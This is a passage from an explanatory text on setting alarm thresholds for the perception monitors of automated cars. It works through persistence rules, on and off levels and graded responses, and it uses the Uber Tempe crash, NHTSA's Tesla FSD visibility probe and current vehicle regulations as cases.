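If each crossing has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the average run lasts ten frames, and 81% of runs reach the third frame. Requiring three crossings in a row then removes only seven of 36 alarms an hour. To get down to one alarm an hour, the monitor would have to require about 35 crossings in a row.

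A rule that requires three consecutive threshold crossings also misses more hazards if their scores are erratic. Suppose a hazard lasts one second and each of its ten frames has an independent 50% chance of crossing the threshold. At least one frame crosses in 99.9% of cases, but three in a row cross in only 51%. If the hazard lasts two seconds, the chance of three in a row rises to 79%.

Requiring several crossings in a row before an alarm can make a threshold transfer worse. In the earlier example based on SelfOracle's Gamma curve, a road with 20% higher scores raised the false alarm rate per frame from 1% to 6.6%. If frames were independent, three false crossings in a row would then occur about ten times an hour instead of once every 28 hours, or about 270 times as often. When crossings come in long runs, the increase is closer to the original factor of 6.6, but then the rule prevents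 few false alarms even on the original road.

### What waiting costs in metres

A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 3 metres between frames. In the earlier example, it needed 90 metres to stop. The table assumes that the first crossing comes exactly 90 metres before a stationary obstacle.

| Crossings required in a row | Delay | Distance travelled | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
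| 1 | none | 0 m | Stops in time |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 6 m | 31 km/h |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 12 m | 43 km/h |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 27 m | 65 km/h |
| 30 | 2.9 s | 87 m | 108 km/h |

Braking 0.2 seconds later is enough to turn a safe stop into a collision at 31 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A persistence rule delays the alarm, so it is suitable only if the score rises well before the last moment to brake. There is enough time for this when a monitor detects fog, but there may not be when it has to react to a child stepping off the kerb.

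When a monitor averages recent scores, the delay before an alarm depends on how far the score jumps. Suppose the normal score is 0.038, the threshold is 0.065 and the monitor averages ten frames. If the score jumps to 0.080, the average crosses the threshold on the seventh frame, after the car has covered 18 metres. If it jumps to 0.350, the average crosses on the first frame. An average therefore reacts faster to extreme scores than a rule that counts crossings, but a single corrupted frame can trigger the alarm.

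### Separate levels for on and off

A score that hovers around the threshold switches the alarm on and off repeatedly. With a threshold of 0.065, the scores 0.066, 0.063, 0.067, 0.062 and 0.068 produce three alarms in half a second. Engineers can prevent this by switching the alarm off only when the score falls below a lower level, such as 0.055. The same five scores then produce one continuous alarm, which starts as early as before.

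But the monitor now has two levels that may not suit the next road. On the hypothetical motorway with tunnels, normal scores in a tunnel average 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.003. If the alarm switches on at 0.065 and off at 0.050, only about one tunnel frame in 2,300 scores low enough to end it. An alarm that starts in a long tunnel would last nearly four minutes on average, even if frames were independent. This monitor would look good if judged by alarms per hour, so engineers should also report the share of driving time spent in alarm.

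### Cheap responses for doubtful alarms

A car that can only continue or stop needs strong evidence before it stops, because an unnecessary stop on a motorway is dangerous. Milder responses can be worthwhile on weaker evidence. The earlier cost rule for alarms extends to several responses if each has its own cost and prevents a different share of the harm. In the invented example below, ignoring a hazard has an average cost of 1,000 units.

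| Response | Cost each time | Harm prevented | Best choice when the probability of a hazard is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | below 0.5% |
| Warn the driver | 1 | 20% | 0.5% to 1.3% |
| Slow down | 5 | 50% | 1.3% to 7.5% |
| Slow down and ask for remote help | 20 | 70% | 7.5% to 40% |
| Stop | 100 | 90% | above 40% |

Each boundary is the probability at which the expected extra harm prevented by the stronger response equals its extra cost. Slowing down costs 4 units more than a warning and prevents another 30% of the harm, or 300 units, so it is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 4/300, or 1.3%. If stopping were the only response, the car would do nothing until the probability reached 11%. At 5%, it would lose 50 units on average by carrying on, compared with 30 if it could slow down.

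How much harm a response prevents depends on how much time remains. A remote operator who needs ten seconds to understand the scene can help a car with a dirty lens, but at 30 metres per second the car covers 300 metres in that time. Warnings also lose their effect if drivers hear too many. Stopping in fog is also risky, because the next driver may not see the car. For this reason some designs, including the test car in Clausthal, have several fallback modes.

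Graded responses also have more thresholds that must transfer to new roads. Hussain and colleagues' simulated car responds in three stages, and a frame with a reconstruction error of 0.058 causes only a warning. On a road where errors are 20% higher, the same frame would have an error of 0.070 and trigger emergency braking, skipping the middle stage. Thresholds based on the probability of harm would avoid this, provided the probability stays accurate on the new road.

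### One second without braking

Uber's test car in Tempe had this kind of delay between detecting an emergency and responding to it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road. The NTSB's report describes the limits in the software in unusually specific terms.

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this delay action suppression, and told investigators that it had added it because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

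| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 72 to 70 km/h | Lidar classification alternates between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | System recognises that she is in the car's path; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Suppression ends; alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
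| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | Operator starts to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. These resets used up most of the warning time, before the emergency limit applied. The vehicle then travelled about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the delay.

After the one-second delay, the system was allowed to brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. If an obstacle stayed in the car's path, this condition almost guaranteed that the system wouldn't brake hard. A car travelling at 19 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead must decelerate at 7.2 m/s² to stop in time. One second later, only 6 metres remain and the car must decelerate at 30 m/s², far more than its brakes can deliver. The delay could therefore help when the hazard was false or moved away, but it removed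 the last chance to stop for a real obstacle that stayed in the path.

Immediate braking at that point would not have prevented the Tempe collision, but it would have reduced the impact speed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at about 56 km/h under the jerk limit then in force, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber introduced later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. The operator was meant to be the main safeguard, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show.

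The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It criticised Uber for combining the delay with a ban on braking when it could only make a collision less severe, and for switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo simulated that factory system in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The system would have given a simple graded response, warning the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and then braking, the more disruptive action, at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit the pedestrian at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

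After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in steps and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 72 km/h before. The deceleration needed to stop within a given distance rises with the square of the speed, so stopping for the same obstacle takes about 3.2 times as much deceleration at the old top speed. Uber had also improved the system's path prediction. The result therefore doesn't show how many false alarms the original software would have raised without the delay, and the NTSB report doesn't give that rate.

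### When cameras can no longer see

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras, since October 2024. FSD should recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images and warn the driver. The investigation concerns warnings that came too late or not at all, and covers nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal.

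When the inquiry moved to its second stage in March 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system had not recognised common conditions that impair camera visibility, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the inquiry covers about 3.2 million cars, and this stage is the last before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall.

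NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, requires Tesla to state the confidence value at which each driver alert appears and, for two versions of its visibility check, the cut-off and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Tesla must also give the time from an obstruction's first appearance to its recognition, and from recognition to the alert. NHTSA also asks about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and how they affected missed detections. It lists threshold tuning as one possible method.

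Thresholds may also transfer poorly within a single car when its software changes. Tesla has changed how its software reads light from the camera sensors, which could shift every score, and in the letter NHTSA asks whether the cut-offs changed as a result.

One request has nothing to do with the threshold itself. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert annoys drivers less when it is wrong, but more of them will miss it when it is right. If only 60% of drivers notice a silent alert in time, a monitor with 90% recall protects drivers in just 54% of cases. (Both figures are invented, and the letter gives no data on how many drivers noticed either version.)

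Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The thresholds and error counts are not public, and there appears to have been no recall or closure by early December. The available documents therefore show that alerts came late, but not whether the cause was a badly set threshold, a score that failed to register glare and fog, or a rule that delayed the alert too long.

### What the rules require

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as low sun blinding a working camera. It sets out a process for finding such conditions, reducing the risk they pose, and watching for new ones after release. It doesn't prescribe an alarm threshold, so the manufacturer has to choose one and justify it.

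The draft UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, takes a similar approach. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product and will have to monitor and report the product's performance on the road. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the draft relies more on these processes and on a safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

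China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about the response. If the person responsible for taking over doesn't react, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

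Regulators don't seem to have settled how to treat thresholds that change after approval. The UN working group's list of future tasks includes "system updates and thresholds", but it is unclear from the summary on GlobalAutoRegs which thresholds this means. The rules may also change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on applying them first met on 15 October 2026, and its tasks include proposing amendments.

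A manufacturer could make a moving threshold easier to assess by limiting its range, for example to between 0.056 and 0.076. In any recording, every frame that crosses 0.076 also crosses each lower value. Recall therefore cannot fall below its level at 0.076, and the false alarm rate per frame cannot exceed its level at 0.056. The same is true if the monitor averages scores over several frames or requires several crossings in a row before it raises an alarm. Two tests, one with the threshold fixed at each end of the range, would cover every value in between.

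However, if the monitor passes both tests on every road, any fixed threshold in that range would pass too, and the car doesn't need an adaptive one to meet its limits. If no single value works on every road, the monitor will fail at least one of the tests on some road. Engineers then have to test the update rule itself on long recordings that include tunnels, rain showers and the other changes it is supposed to handle.
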